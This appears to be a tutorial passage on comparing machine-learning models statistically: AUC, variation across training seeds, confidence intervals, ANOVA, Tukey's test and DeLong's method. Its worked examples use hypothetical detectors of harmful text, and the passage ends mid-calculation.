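# Repeated training trials, ANOVA and confidence intervals in comparing machine-learning models

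## AUC, repeated trials and what a difference between models can mean

Researchers compare machine-learning methods by training a model with each one and seeing which model scores higher on examples with known answers. Training involves chance, so running the same method twice produces different models with different scores. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) describe encountering this problem in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, while teaching language models to reason in Greek. They trained one model three times, changing only the seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training. The scores were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 out of 100. The gap of 7.7 points between the highest and lowest was larger than any effect of data or recipe they had measured. Until then, they had concluded that recipe B was worse than recipe A if it scored lower, which follows only if a second run of A would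 give the same score as the first.

The common remedy is to train each method many times and compare the averages. Researchers then use confidence intervals, p-values and one-way analysis of variance (ANOVA), which tests whether several groups have equal means, to decide whether the averages differ by more than chance. They first have to decide which kind of random variation to count as chance.

### How AUC works

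Many models give each example a numerical score instead of a yes or no. A detector of harmful text, for instance, gives higher scores to more suspicious messages. Whoever runs the detector picks a threshold and blocks every message that scores above it. A lower threshold blocks more of the harmful messages but also more of the harmless ones. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots this trade-off over all possible thresholds, and AUC, also written AUROC, is the area under that curve.

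The area also has a meaning that needs no curve, which Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, explained to radiologists. It is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative case. To compute it, one compares every positive with every negative. A pair earns 1 point if the positive case has the higher score, half a point for a tie and nothing otherwise, and AUC is the average over all pairs:

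AUC = (pairs in the right order + ½ × ties) ÷ (number of positives × number of negatives)

Three harmful messages with scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and three harmless ones with scores of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 form nine pairs of one harmful and one harmless message.

| | Harmless, 0.6 | Harmless, 0.4 | Harmless, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Harmful, 0.7 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Harmful, 0.4 | 0 | ½ | 1 |

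The points add up to 7.5, so the AUC is 7.5 ÷ 9, or 0.833. A detector that ranks every harmful message above every harmless one has an AUC of 1, and random guessing averages 0.5. Hanley and McNeil give a larger example, in which one reader rated CT images of 109 patients on a five-step scale from definitely normal to definitely abnormal. The 58 normal and 51 abnormal images form 2,958 pairs. Their points add up to 2,642, so the AUC is 0.893.

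Machine learning adopted AUC from signal detection and medicine. *The Use of the Area Under the ROC Curve* (Bradley, 1997) tested it on six learning algorithms and six medical data sets and recommended it over accuracy as a single-number measure. Unlike accuracy, AUC doesn't depend on the choice of threshold or on how common positive cases are. However, AUC summarizes performance across all thresholds, while a working detector uses only one. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026), two detectors of harmful prompts differ by only 0.007 in average AUC, but when each is set to flag 1% of harmless prompts, one catches 80% of harmful prompts and the other 71%.

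### Trained models and training methods

A training method consists of an algorithm, its settings and its data, and each run produces a different trained model. Dietterich (1998), in *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms*, used two products to illustrate the difference between choosing a model and choosing a method. A company that sells an instrument for classifying blood cells puts the same trained model in every device, so it wants the best model it can find. An e-mail program with a junk filter ships with the method itself, which will retrain on each customer's mail, so the company selling it wants the method that does best on average.

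A single trained model can perform very differently from its method's average. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran the same further training of a language model 16 times. They assigned rewards at random, which makes this a deliberately extreme case. The model started at 13.5% accuracy and gained 4.5 percentage points on average, but the best run ended at 80%, which would badly mislead anyone who saw only that run.

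A trial is one complete cycle of training a model and scoring it. Several things can change from one trial to the next.

The random seed is the easiest thing to vary between trials. It usually sets the model's starting weights and the order in which training examples arrive. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) separated these effects by training three groups of five language models. The first group varied in both, the second only in starting weights and the third only in data order. The standard deviation of the final loss (the error that training tries to reduce) was 0.0082, 0.0076 and 0.0072 respectively. Varying either one alone produced nearly as much spread as varying both, though five models give only a rough estimate of spread. Fixing the seed does not always remove the randomness. *Performance Consistency of Learning Methods for Information Retrieval Tasks* (2025) identifies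 the way graphics processors optimise their calculations as another source, and cites work in which researchers could reproduce a training run exactly on one machine but not on another.

Changes in the training examples also matter. Dietterich notes that adding or deleting a few may alter the resulting model a great deal, a well-known weakness of decision trees. With a small test set, one model can beat another even though the two would do equally well on the whole population. Mislabeled test cases add further noise.

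A careless search for good settings, known as tuning, can also decide a comparison before any statistical analysis begins. Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, tuned methods that learn to act from recorded behaviour. On 49 data sets, a method called IQL did better than one called BCQ after the team tuned both, reversing the order that the original implementations gave. Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau (2026), in *Crossing the Validation Crisis*, treat tuning as part of the method, provided that it uses only training data.

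Most repeated trials are one of two kinds. A seed-only trial changes the random seed and keeps the training and test data fixed. A resampled trial also changes which examples are used for training and which for testing, so its scores combine several sources of variation.

### Three detectors, ten trials each

Suppose a laboratory has three methods, A, B and C, for training a detector of harmful text. It first runs 10 seed-only trials of each. The mean AUCs are 0.842, 0.848 and 0.861, with a standard deviation of 0.010 for each method.

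The standard deviation measures how far single trials scatter around their mean. It is calculated by squaring each score's distance from the mean, adding the squares, dividing by one less than the number of trials and taking the square root. *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (2026) reports AUCs of 0.635, 0.627 and 0.619 for one method on trivia questions, using three seeds. The mean is 0.627, so the distances are 0.008, 0 and −0.008. Their squares add up to 0.000128, dividing by two gives 0.000064, and the square root is 0.008. A second method in the same paper had a standard deviation of 0.009 over four seeds, so the invented 0.010 is an ordinary figure.

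Running more trials reduces the uncertainty about the mean, but not the standard deviation, which describes single trials. For independent trials, this uncertainty, called the standard error, is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of trials. With a standard deviation of 0.010 and 10 trials, the standard error is 0.010 ÷ √10 = 0.0032, and 40 trials would halve it.

A 95% confidence interval extends to either side of the mean by the standard error multiplied by a factor from the t distribution. For 10 trials the factor is 2.26, so with a standard error of 0.0032 the interval extends 2.26 × 0.0032 = 0.0072 each way. The factor would be 1.96 if the laboratory knew the true standard deviation, but it is larger because the laboratory has to estimate the standard deviation from the same 10 scores.

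| Detector | Mean AUC | Standard deviation | Standard error | 95% interval for the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.842 | 0.010 | 0.0032 | 0.835 to 0.849 |
| B | 0.848 | 0.010 | 0.0032 | 0.841 to 0.855 |
| C | 0.861 | 0.010 | 0.0032 | 0.854 to 0.868 |

A 95% confidence level means that if the laboratory repeated the whole set of 10 trials many times and built an interval from each set, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true mean, which is the average over endless trials under the same conditions. This holds when the trials are independent and their scores roughly follow a bell curve. In seed-only trials, "the same conditions" include the same training data and test cases.

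Papers often report a plus-or-minus value without defining it. For detector A, that value could be 0.010 (the standard deviation), 0.0032 (the standard error) or 0.0072 (the half-width of the confidence interval). *Corrective Diffusion Language Models* (2025) avoids this ambiguity by stating that its error bars are standard deviations across training seeds, not standard errors.

B's mean is 0.006 above A's. The standard error of a difference between two independent means is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. Here it is 0.0045, so the gap is 1.34 standard errors. If A and B had the same true mean, the trials were independent, and both sets of scores followed bell curves of equal width, a gap of at least 0.006 in either direction would occur in about 20% of such experiments. This proportion is the p-value, 0.20. By convention, researchers call a difference significant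 when the p-value is below 0.05, so the difference between A and B is not significant.

The p-value of 0.20 is calculated on the assumption that A and B have equal true means, so it cannot also be the probability that they do. Williams (2026), in *A Review of and Best Practices for Comparing Machine Learning Models*, repeats the American Statistical Association's warning against reading a p-value as the probability that the null hypothesis (here, equal means) is true. If someone ran A's recipe 20 times and labelled the last 10 trials B, the true means would certainly be equal, but the data could still produce a p-value of 0.20, or even 0.01.

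### Better at what, and for whom

C's mean is 0.019 above A's. Whether C is "really better" depends on what will change the next time someone uses the method. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, advise researchers to decide what will be new when the model is used before choosing how to divide their data. They add that repetition creates no new patients. Likewise, repeating the trials here creates no new messages.

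A laboratory may keep its training data and test cases, train again with only a new seed, and want to know whether C would still perform better. Trials that vary only the seed test this directly, and running more of them gives a more precise estimate. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, consider most benchmark comparisons to be about the difference on one given test collection.

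A company that will run the detector on next month's messages needs to know more, because C may happen to suit the messages in the test set. All ten of C's models could benefit from this, and then the spread between trials would not reveal it and, as Knopov and Shvai show, more trials would not reduce it. Uncertainty that comes from having a finite set of test cases is called case-sampling error. *AERIC* (2026), which describes a real detector of harmful dialogue, gives intervals for this kind of error. On one set of 1,094 test cases, the detector's AUC is 0.714, with a 95% interval from 0.684 to 0.743. The interval is calculated by redrawing the test cases at random while keeping the trained detector fixed, so it does not include variation from retraining.

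The maker of the junk filter cannot know what mail its customers will receive, so it needs a method that does well across many possible training sets. Eve and colleagues therefore define a learning algorithm's performance as an average over test data, training data and the algorithm's internal randomness. Running ten seeds on one training set captures only the variation from internal randomness. Williams writes that a researcher would ideally have several independent training sets, but few have that much data, and repeatedly redividing a single collection produces overlapping sets.

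Trials on harmful text, however many, cannot show whether C will also do better on other tasks, such as finding spam or fraud. Omi and colleagues trained more than 160,000 models on 114 data sets and found that no method dominated and that the best-performing methods changed from one environment to the next. To generalise across tasks, Williams treats the tasks as the random sample, so each task counts as one observation however many trials it contains.

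Each of these questions involves a different source of variation, and researchers disagree about which source matters most. Kirouane and Petrocheilos put the error from drawing 1,000 test questions at plus or minus 3.4 points, judged training variation to be about twice as large, and concluded that the error bar should reflect training variation. *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for models that interpret images and video, argues instead that the choice of test items is the main source of variation and that repeated seeds cannot measure it. Its three-seed check found standard deviations below 0.5 points, but that check reran one finished model without retraining it, so it has little bearing on Kirouane and Petrocheilos's result. *From transcription to semantic corpus analysis* (2026), a study of sentence matching in ancient languages, found the two sources to be about the same size, with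 a standard deviation in AUC of 0.013 over three training seeds. The balance evidently depends on the method and the test set, so a laboratory has to measure it for its own case. Other researchers would begin with the size of the gap, since a gain of 0.006 in AUC can be real and still too small to justify replacing detector A.

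## The case for testing trial scores with one-way ANOVA

Researchers who put training variation first treat retraining as the experiment and each trial as one observation, just as agronomists treat each plot of land as one when comparing fertilisers. Ronald Fisher developed analysis of variance in the 1920s for such field experiments. The laboratory with three detectors has the same problem, since it has ten results for each detector and must determine whether the detectors differ on average.

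Knopov and Shvai formalize this view. They treat training a model and scoring it on a fixed test set as one experiment, which each new seed repeats independently. For a given test set, one method's scores are therefore independent draws from the same distribution, and their sample variance is an unbiased estimate of the total variance from everything that changes between runs. The laboratory does not need to know how much of the spread comes from starting weights and how much from data order.

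Many published comparisons have much less evidence behind them. *An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction* (2026) covers 101 studies, in which the most common number of replications was one. Of the 83 studies with some kind of repetition, only 32 reported how much their results varied. Reporting only the best run is worse still, because it inflates the score. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) measured this effect on nearly 2,000 data sets for random forests, which combine many randomised decision trees. Reporting the best seed's score instead of the mean raised AUC by 0.012 with 5 seeds, 0.016 with 10 and 0.026 with 100. In the running example, if scores follow a bell curve, the best of ten would on average lie 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. Detector A's best run would then score about 0.857 and look better than B's mean of 0.848.

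Logistic regression showed no gain in the same experiment because it produces the same model with every seed. Ten trials that differed only in seed would give ten identical scores, with no variation to test against. The argument for treating trials as observations therefore applies only to methods that involve chance.

One-way ANOVA compares all of a laboratory's detectors in a single test with a 5% risk of a false positive. The laboratory could instead compare them two at a time with t-tests, which divide the difference between two means by its standard error, but the risk of a false positive would grow with the number of pairs. Three detectors form three pairs. If all three were equally good and each t-test had a 5% risk of a false positive, the risk of at least one would be about 12%. With nine equally good detectors, there would be 36 pairs and the risk would be more than 50%.

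One-way ANOVA also makes better use of few trials, because it estimates the spread from all methods together. Suppose a laboratory runs only three trials for each of five methods. A t-test on two of them estimates the spread with 4 degrees of freedom (independent pieces of information), so a difference has to exceed 2.78 standard errors to be significant. Using all five methods gives 10 degrees of freedom, which lowers the threshold to 2.23.

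### How the F test works

Take k methods with n trials each. Let yᵢⱼ be the score of method i in trial j, ȳᵢ the mean of method i, and ȳ the mean of all scores. Each score's distance from the overall mean has two parts:

yᵢⱼ − ȳ = (ȳᵢ − ȳ) + (yᵢⱼ − ȳᵢ)

The first bracket is how far the method's mean lies from the overall mean, and the second is how far the trial lies from its own method's mean. Squaring both sides and adding over all trials gives the two squared parts plus a cross-product. The cross-product vanishes, because the distances of a method's trials from their own mean always add up to zero. What remains is

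Σ(yᵢⱼ − ȳ)² = n Σ(ȳᵢ − ȳ)² + Σ(yᵢⱼ − ȳᵢ)²

or, in words, the total sum of squares equals the between-group sum of squares plus the within-group sum of squares.

The two sums are not yet comparable, since they contain different amounts of information. The k distances between method means and the overall mean add up to zero, so anyone who knows k − 1 of them can work out the last. The between-group sum therefore has k − 1 degrees of freedom. For the same reason each method contributes n − 1 to the within-group sum, which makes k(n − 1) in all. Dividing each sum by its degrees of freedom gives a mean square, and F is their ratio:

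F = [between-group sum ÷ (k − 1)] ÷ [within-group sum ÷ k(n − 1)]

The ratio works as a test because both mean squares estimate the same quantity when the methods are equal. Let σ² be the true variance of single trials. The within-group mean square estimates σ² whether or not the methods differ. The mean of n trials has variance σ²/n, so if all true means are equal, n times the variance of the observed means, which is the between-group mean square, also estimates σ². F is then near 1. If the true means differ, only the between-group mean square grows.

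For the three detectors, the overall mean is 0.8503, and the method means differ from it by −0.0083, −0.0023 and 0.0107. The squares of these differences add up to 0.0001887, and multiplying by the 10 trials per method gives a between-group sum of squares of 0.001887. Each method has a variance of 0.010² = 0.0001 with 9 degrees of freedom, so the within-group sum of squares is 3 × 9 × 0.0001 = 0.0027.

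| Source of variation | Sum of squares | Degrees of freedom | Mean square | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between methods | 0.001887 | 2 | 0.000943 | 9.43 |
| Within methods | 0.002700 | 27 | 0.000100 | |
| Total | 0.004587 | 29 | | |

Statisticians write this result as F(2, 27) = 9.43. With three methods, the p-value is (1 + 2F/27)^(−27/2), which comes to 0.0008. If the three methods had the same true mean, fewer than one experiment in a thousand would produce an F this large. Because F exceeds the 5% threshold of 3.35, the laboratory can reject the hypothesis that all three means are equal.

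With only two methods, F is the square of the t statistic. A and B differ by 1.34 standard errors, so an ANOVA on just those two gives an F of 1.8.

### Which detectors differ

A large F shows that the means are not all equal, but not which ones differ. Tukey's HSD (honestly significant difference) compares every pair while holding the risk of any false positive at 5%. It rests on the gap between the highest and the lowest mean. If all methods were equal and even that gap stayed below some threshold in 95% of experiments, then in those experiments no other pair could exceed the threshold either. The threshold is

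q × √(within-group mean square ÷ n)

where q comes from a table of the studentized range, the distribution of the widest gap among several means, measured in standard errors. For three means and 27 degrees of freedom, q is 3.51. The threshold is 3.51 × √(0.0001 ÷ 10) = 0.011. A separate t-test with the same estimate of spread would ask for only 0.009, so protection against false positives raises the bar by about a fifth.

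| Pair | Difference in mean AUC | Tukey's 95% interval | Significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| C and A | 0.019 | 0.008 to 0.030 | yes |
| C and B | 0.013 | 0.002 to 0.024 | yes |
| B and A | 0.006 | −0.005 to 0.017 | no |

C differs from both A and B, but the test does not detect a difference between A and B. They may still differ, since B's true advantage over A could be as large as 0.017, nearly the observed gap between C and A.

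Tukey's method controls false positives without requiring a significant F test first. This weakens the claim that a joint test is safer, since a laboratory that wants to know which detector is best could compare the pairs directly. The two procedures can also disagree in borderline cases, where the F test is significant but no pair is, or the reverse. The F test still has an advantage when the question is about the whole group, such as whether the choice among several recipes matters at all.

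### What the test assumes, and what F leaves out

The calculation assumes independent trials. Runs with fresh seeds on fixed data meet this condition for questions about that data, but the same runs can be dependent when the question is how results would change with new data. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) reports an experiment with 64 training runs in each condition, drawing the audit data 8 times and training from 8 seeds on each draw. To estimate how much the results would change with new data, the study averaged the seeds within each draw and built its interval from the 8 averages. An interval that treated all 64 runs as independent draws of data would have been narrower by a median factor of 2.1.

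The test also assumes that all methods have the same true variance, because it uses a single pooled estimate. The detectors meet this condition by construction. Suppose instead that A and B had standard deviations of 0.003 and C had 0.017. The pooled estimate and F would hardly change. The gap of 0.006 between A and B would be 4.5 times its own standard error, but Tukey's test would miss it because it is below the threshold of 0.011. Welch's test does not use a pooled estimate.

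Finally, each method's scores should roughly follow a bell curve. AUC cannot exceed 1, so scores close to 1 are skewed. Moderate skew does little harm, because means of ten trials follow a bell curve more closely than single scores do.

Even when all three conditions hold, F does not measure how large or how useful a difference is. If the laboratory ran 40 trials per method and got the same means and standard deviations, F would rise from 9.4 to 37.7. Researchers often also report eta-squared, the between-group sum of squares divided by the total, which is 0.41 for the detectors and would be 0.39 with 40 trials. Eta-squared depends less on the number of trials, but it measures the gaps between methods relative to the variation between training runs, so less erratic training would raise it without improving any detector's average. F also does not cover what would happen with other test messages,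 an objection that Marcus Maloof raised in 2002 against using ANOVA on AUC.

A recent comparison shows how much can depend on the step after the F test. *Leakage-Robust Evaluation and Data-Scale Sensitivity of Attention-Enhanced Multi-Task Learning* (Shamim, Nuruzzaman and colleagues, 2026) compares five neural networks that judge how worn a jet engine is from its sensor readings. Each network was trained from five random seeds on the same split of the data and scored by F1, which combines the share of a class's cases that a model finds with the share of its predictions of that class that are correct. F1 is unrelated to the F of ANOVA. A one-way ANOVA on the scores gave F(4, 20) = 8.63, with a p-value of 0.0003 and an eta-squared of 0.63.

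One poor baseline produced most of the large F, so it is not strong support for the new network, AMTLNet. AMTLNet scored 83.43 and the best existing network 83.38, and Tukey's HSD gave an adjusted p-value of 1.0 for the difference. The only model clearly different from the rest was the weakest, a plain convolutional network at 75.83, which scored significantly lower than three of the other four. The team states that AMTLNet does not beat the best baseline. In the abstract, they claim that it significantly outperforms a simpler network trained on the same two tasks, but the adjusted p-value for that pair on F1 was 0.0745.

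A reader can check a published F value using only the means, standard deviations and number of trials. Here the between-group mean square is 56.0 and the average of the squared standard deviations is 5.2, which would give an F of 10.8 instead of the published 8.63. The published value is almost exactly right if the standard deviations were calculated by dividing the sum of squared deviations by five, the number of trials, instead of four. AMTLNet's five individual scores, which the paper lists, confirm that they were. The F test is therefore sound on this point, but the paper's confidence interval for AMTLNet's F1 score is about a tenth too narrow. The standard deviations also range from 0.72 to 3.19, so the assumption of equal variances looks doubtful.

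### Matching the trials

The laboratory can make its trials more informative by matching them. Instead of giving each method its own data splits, it trains all three methods on the same splits and compares their scores within each one. Some splits happen to put easier messages in the test set, and every method then scores higher. One-way ANOVA treats this shared variation as noise. Repeated-measures ANOVA removes it, using the model

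yᵢⱼ = μ + αᵢ + bⱼ + εᵢⱼ

Here μ is the overall mean, αᵢ is the amount by which method i differs from it, bⱼ is the effect of split j, which is the same for all methods, and εᵢⱼ is the residual. The within-group sum of squares now divides into a sum of squares for the splits and a residual sum of squares. The test compares the mean square for methods with the residual mean square, which has (k − 1)(n − 1) degrees of freedom.

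Suppose the laboratory collects four separate batches of messages, divides each into training and test data, and trains every method once per batch. These invented scores have the same means as before:

| | Batch 1 | Batch 2 | Batch 3 | Batch 4 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.815 | 0.829 | 0.854 | 0.870 | 0.842 |
| B | 0.817 | 0.842 | 0.854 | 0.879 | 0.848 |
| C | 0.829 | 0.850 | 0.873 | 0.892 | 0.861 |
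| Mean | 0.820 | 0.840 | 0.860 | 0.880 | 0.850 |

C has the highest score in every batch, but A's scores alone range from 0.815 to 0.870, a spread far wider than any gap between methods. The sum of squares for methods is 0.000755 on 2 degrees of freedom, which gives a mean square of 0.000377. The remaining sum of squares is 0.006070, of which 0.006000 comes from differences between batches and 0.000070 is residual.

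| Test | Sum of squares used as noise | Degrees of freedom | Mean square | F | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-way ANOVA | 0.006070 | 9 | 0.000674 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| Repeated-measures ANOVA | 0.000070 | 6 | 0.0000117 | 32.3 | 0.0006 |

The same twelve scores show no sign of a difference in one analysis but strong evidence of one in the other. Using the residual mean square lowers Tukey's threshold from 0.051 to 0.007. C again differs significantly from both A and B, which still do not differ significantly from each other.

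The benefit of matching grows with the correlation between the methods' scores. If each method's scores have variance σ² and any two methods' scores have correlation ρ, the difference between two means over n trials has variance 2σ²(1 − ρ)/n. A correlation of 0.9 cuts this variance to a tenth of its value at zero correlation. If the scores are uncorrelated, matching leaves the variance unchanged and lowers the error degrees of freedom. With three methods and ten trials each, they fall from 27 to 18, which raises the 5% threshold for F from 3.35 to 3.55.

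Using the same data splits usually makes models' scores strongly correlated, because a hard test set is hard for every model. Using the same seeds may not, because two networks with different layers get different starting weights from the same seed, which may help one and hurt the other. Shamim and colleagues used the same five seeds for all their networks and still chose one-way ANOVA, which loses little statistical power if sharing seeds doesn't correlate the scores.

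A study can also match on data and seeds together. *On Cross-Validation for Hyperparameter Optimization of Deep Learning Image Classifiers* (2026) compares procedures for choosing a model's settings, and its experiments combine each of five training subsamples with each of several seeds. The analysis fits a statistical model to the differences in AUC between procedures under matched conditions, with random effects for subsample and seed. As a check, it also averages the differences over seeds and builds an interval from the five subsample means alone, to avoid counting many seeds on one subsample as many samples of data.

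With three or more methods, repeated-measures ANOVA also assumes sphericity, meaning that the difference in scores between two methods has the same variance across splits for every pair. This assumption fails if the scores of A and B always rise and fall together while those of C vary independently. The usual remedy, the Greenhouse–Geisser correction, multiplies both degrees of freedom by a factor ε, which equals 1 when sphericity holds. When it does not hold, ε is smaller, which raises the p-value.

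Feger, Boland and Dietze (2025) needed that correction in *Limited Generalizability in Argument Mining*. They tested how well four language models recognise arguments in text, training each model on one of 17 data sets and testing it on each of the 17. They treated the 289 combinations as matched units and ran everything three times. The difference between models was significant, with F(3, 864) = 69.47 and ε = 0.56, and remained so after the correction. Follow-up tests on matched scores showed that the difference was due to one model, WRAP, which had an average F1 score of 0.61, compared with 0.56 to 0.58 for the others.

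Although that F is large, the choice of model accounted for about 3% of the variance. The 864 degrees of freedom also overstate how much independent information the data contain. The 289 combinations reuse the same 17 data sets, so a data set that happens to suit WRAP affects many combinations at once.

### Bradley's early case for ANOVA on AUC

Bradley's 1997 study, which recommended AUC over accuracy, also made an early case for testing AUC with analysis of variance. He compared nine classifiers built from six algorithms: a decision-tree method with two ways of pruning, a neural network in three sizes, a second decision-tree method called C4.5, a nearest-neighbour method, a quadratic discriminant and a perceptron, which is a single artificial neuron. The six medical data sets were small, with 113 to 768 examples each.

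Bradley used 10-fold cross-validation, which divides the data into ten parts and trains ten times, each time leaving out a different part for testing. All nine classifiers used the same divisions, so each data set produced a table of 90 AUCs, with a row for each fold and a column for each classifier. He analysed each table with a two-way ANOVA. The arithmetic is the same as for the matched detectors, with 9 × 8 = 72 residual degrees of freedom.

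He considered a one-way ANOVA and gave two reasons against it. The test assumes that the groups are independent, but his classifiers shared their training and test data. It can also be less sensitive because it counts differences between folds as noise. He had no scientific interest in those differences, but he hoped to find them because removing them from the noise helps only if they exist.

The standard deviation of AUC across folds averaged 0.077, nearly eight times that of the three detectors. Bradley compared it with the standard error predicted by a formula that uses only the AUC and the number of test cases, which also averaged 0.077. Most of the scatter evidently came from tiny test sets. In the smallest data set, on bleeding after heart surgery, each fold contained about 11 patients, so a few hard cases could lower every classifier's score at once.

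The ANOVA on AUC was significant at the 1% level on all six data sets. The ANOVA on accuracy was significant on five, and F was larger for AUC on every data set except the breast cancer data. Accuracy did not separate the classifiers on the images of cervical cells, where the perceptron and two differently pruned decision trees all had an accuracy of 85.0%, but the perceptron's AUC was 0.978 and the trees' were 0.881 and 0.887.

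On the bleeding data, C4.5 had an accuracy of 71.7%, close to that of the other models, but an AUC of 0.487, no better than guessing. Its pruned tree hardly ever predicted heavy bleeding. Only a quarter of the patients bled heavily, so a classifier that never predicted it would have been right about 75% of the time.

Bradley concluded that AUC is the more sensitive measure, and the results support this for these data sets. A larger F means that the differences between the classifiers' scores were large compared with the noise. It doesn't show that AUC ranked the nine classifiers correctly, because their true ranking on these data sets is unknown.

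Bradley used Duncan's multiple range test to find out which classifiers differed. Like Tukey's test, it declares two classifiers different when their means differ by more than a multiplier times the square root of the residual mean square divided by the number of folds. Tukey's multiplier is the same for every pair, about 4.5 for nine means and 72 degrees of freedom. Duncan's depends on how far apart the two classifiers are in the ranking, and ranges from about 2.8 for neighbours to 3.3 for the best and the worst. Duncan's test therefore finds more differences, including more false ones. Used alone on nine equally good classifiers, it has a 1 − 0.95⁸, or 34%, chance of declaring at least one difference. Bradley ran it only after a significant ANOVA, which limits that risk to 5% when all nine are equal. But a single bad classifier can make the ANOVA significant, and the risk of a false difference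 among the other eight could then reach 30%.

A more basic weakness is that a classifier's ten scores are not independent, because any two of the ten training sets share eight-ninths of their examples. *Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning* (2026) explains that the variance of such scores understates the uncertainty of their mean. Baygin and colleagues accept the usual standard error across folds only as a description. Bradley's two-way design does not solve this problem. It removes the effects a fold has on all classifiers alike, but if the shared examples happen to suit one classifier, that classifier benefits in all ten folds.

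Researchers who use cross-validation often try to reduce the dependence between scores before they run the ANOVA. Martínez Crespo, Ribes and colleagues (2026), in *QT-Net*, compared neural networks that predict properties of atoms inside molecules. They repeated 5-fold cross-validation five times, which gave 25 scores per network. These scores were related because all 25 models were tested on the same held-out kinds of atom and the folds within a repeat overlapped in training data. The team therefore averaged each repeat into one score, so that the analysis would not count 25 related scores as 25 separate observations. They then ran a repeated-measures ANOVA with the five repeats as the matched units, and used Tukey's HSD to set the smallest difference that would count as significant. The team rightly describes the five averaged scores as only approximately independent, since every repeat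 divides the same collection of molecules.

The choice of follow-up test needs the same care. *On Improving Graph Neural Networks for QSAR by Pre-training on Extended-Connectivity Fingerprints* (2026), which also predicts properties of molecules, follows a suggestion from Ash and colleagues to compare models over repeated cross-validation. It averages the folds within each repeat because single folds can be noisy on small data sets. It notes that the ordinary form of Tukey's HSD assumes independent observations, while the scores of two models on the same repeat form a pair. Using the residual mean square, as with the four batches of messages, accounts for the pairing but not for the overlap between repeats. The study had 199 repeats for each test, which would make Tukey's threshold more than six times smaller than it would be with five repeats, even though the data would contain no additional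 molecules.

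## The case for counting the test cases as well as the trials

All 30 of the laboratory's models score the same test messages. If those messages happen to suit C, its advantage in the F test may vanish on another set of messages, however many trials the laboratory runs.

Maloof (2002), in *On Machine Learning, ROC Analysis, and Statistical Tests of Significance*, traces the problem to the ANOVA model, which has terms for the algorithms and the training sets but none for the test cases. A significant result therefore generalises to new training sets but not to new examples, which are what most researchers care about. To draw conclusions about new examples, researchers also have to estimate the case-sampling error.

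### How far off one AUC can be

Hanley and McNeil worked out a standard error that needs only the AUC itself, A, and the numbers of positive and negative cases, P and N:

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (P − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (N − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] ÷ (P × N)

Q₁ is the chance that two random positive cases both score above one random negative case, and is roughly A ÷ (2 − A). Q₂ is the chance that one random positive case scores above two random negative cases. GraphPad, a statistics software company, gives the usual approximation as 2A² ÷ (1 + A).

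These two terms account for pairs that share a message. A test set of 100 harmful and 100 harmless messages contains 10,000 pairs. If the pairs were independent, an AUC of 0.85 would have a standard error of √(0.85 × 0.15 ÷ 10,000), or 0.0036. But each harmful message appears in 100 pairs, and a mildly worded one may score below most of the harmless messages. With Q₁ = 0.739 and Q₂ = 0.781, the formula gives a standard error of 0.0275, nearly eight times as large.

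The approximations for Q₁ and Q₂ assume a particular distribution of scores, but the formula is accurate enough for planning when scores follow bell curves. Knopov and Shvai found that in this case it gives a variance within about 2% of the correct value for AUCs up to 0.75, but 13% too high at 0.90.

A 95% interval based on this standard error extends 0.054 on either side of the AUC, compared with 0.0072 for the interval from ten trials. Averaging over trials hardly reduces the standard error if a method's ten models rank the messages in much the same order, because all ten AUCs then contain almost the same error. Using more messages does reduce the standard error, which falls to 0.0087 with 1,000 of each kind.

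### Two detectors on the same messages

This error affects a comparison less than it affects a single AUC, because a difficult set of messages lowers the scores of both detectors. *A method of comparing the areas under receiver operating characteristic curves* (1983) used the correlation between two AUCs from the same patients to reduce the standard error of their difference. It assumed that the underlying ratings follow bell curves. *Comparing the areas under two or more correlated receiver operating characteristic curves* (DeLong, DeLong and Clarke-Pearson, 1988) introduced the method that most researchers now use, which does not need this assumption.

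DeLong's method gives every test case a placement value. For a harmful message, this is the share of harmless messages that score below it, with ties counting half. For a harmless message, it is the share of harmful messages that score above it. Averaging the placement values over either class gives the AUC.

In the earlier AUC example, a detector scored the three harmful messages 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and the three harmless ones 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. Suppose a second detector scores the same harmful messages 0.8, 0.9 and 0.5 and the same harmless ones 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2.

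| Message | Placement, first detector | Placement, second detector | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful 1 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0 |
| Harmful 2 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0 |
| Harmful 3 | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.167 |
| Harmless 1 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0 |
| Harmless 2 | 0.833 | 1.000 | 0.167 |
| Harmless 3 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0 |

The AUCs are 0.833 and 0.889, and the differences in the last column average 0.056 in each class. The squared standard error of the gap between the AUCs is the variance of the differences among the harmful messages divided by the number of those messages, plus the same quantity for the harmless messages. Here the variance is 0.0093 in each class, so the standard error is √(0.0093 ÷ 3 + 0.0093 ÷ 3), or 0.079. Treating the two AUCs as independent would give a standard error of 0.25. Six messages are far too few for a real analysis, but using the same cases typically reduces the standard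 error when detectors agree about which messages are hard.

The method treats the trained models as fixed. A laboratory with ten trials per method can still use it on the means, by averaging each message's placement values over a method's ten models before taking differences. Suppose the laboratory does this with 100 harmful and 100 harmless messages, and the result implies that A's and C's means would have a correlation of 0.8 over redrawn test sets. The standard error of their difference is then

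0.0275 × √(2 × (1 − 0.8)) = 0.0174

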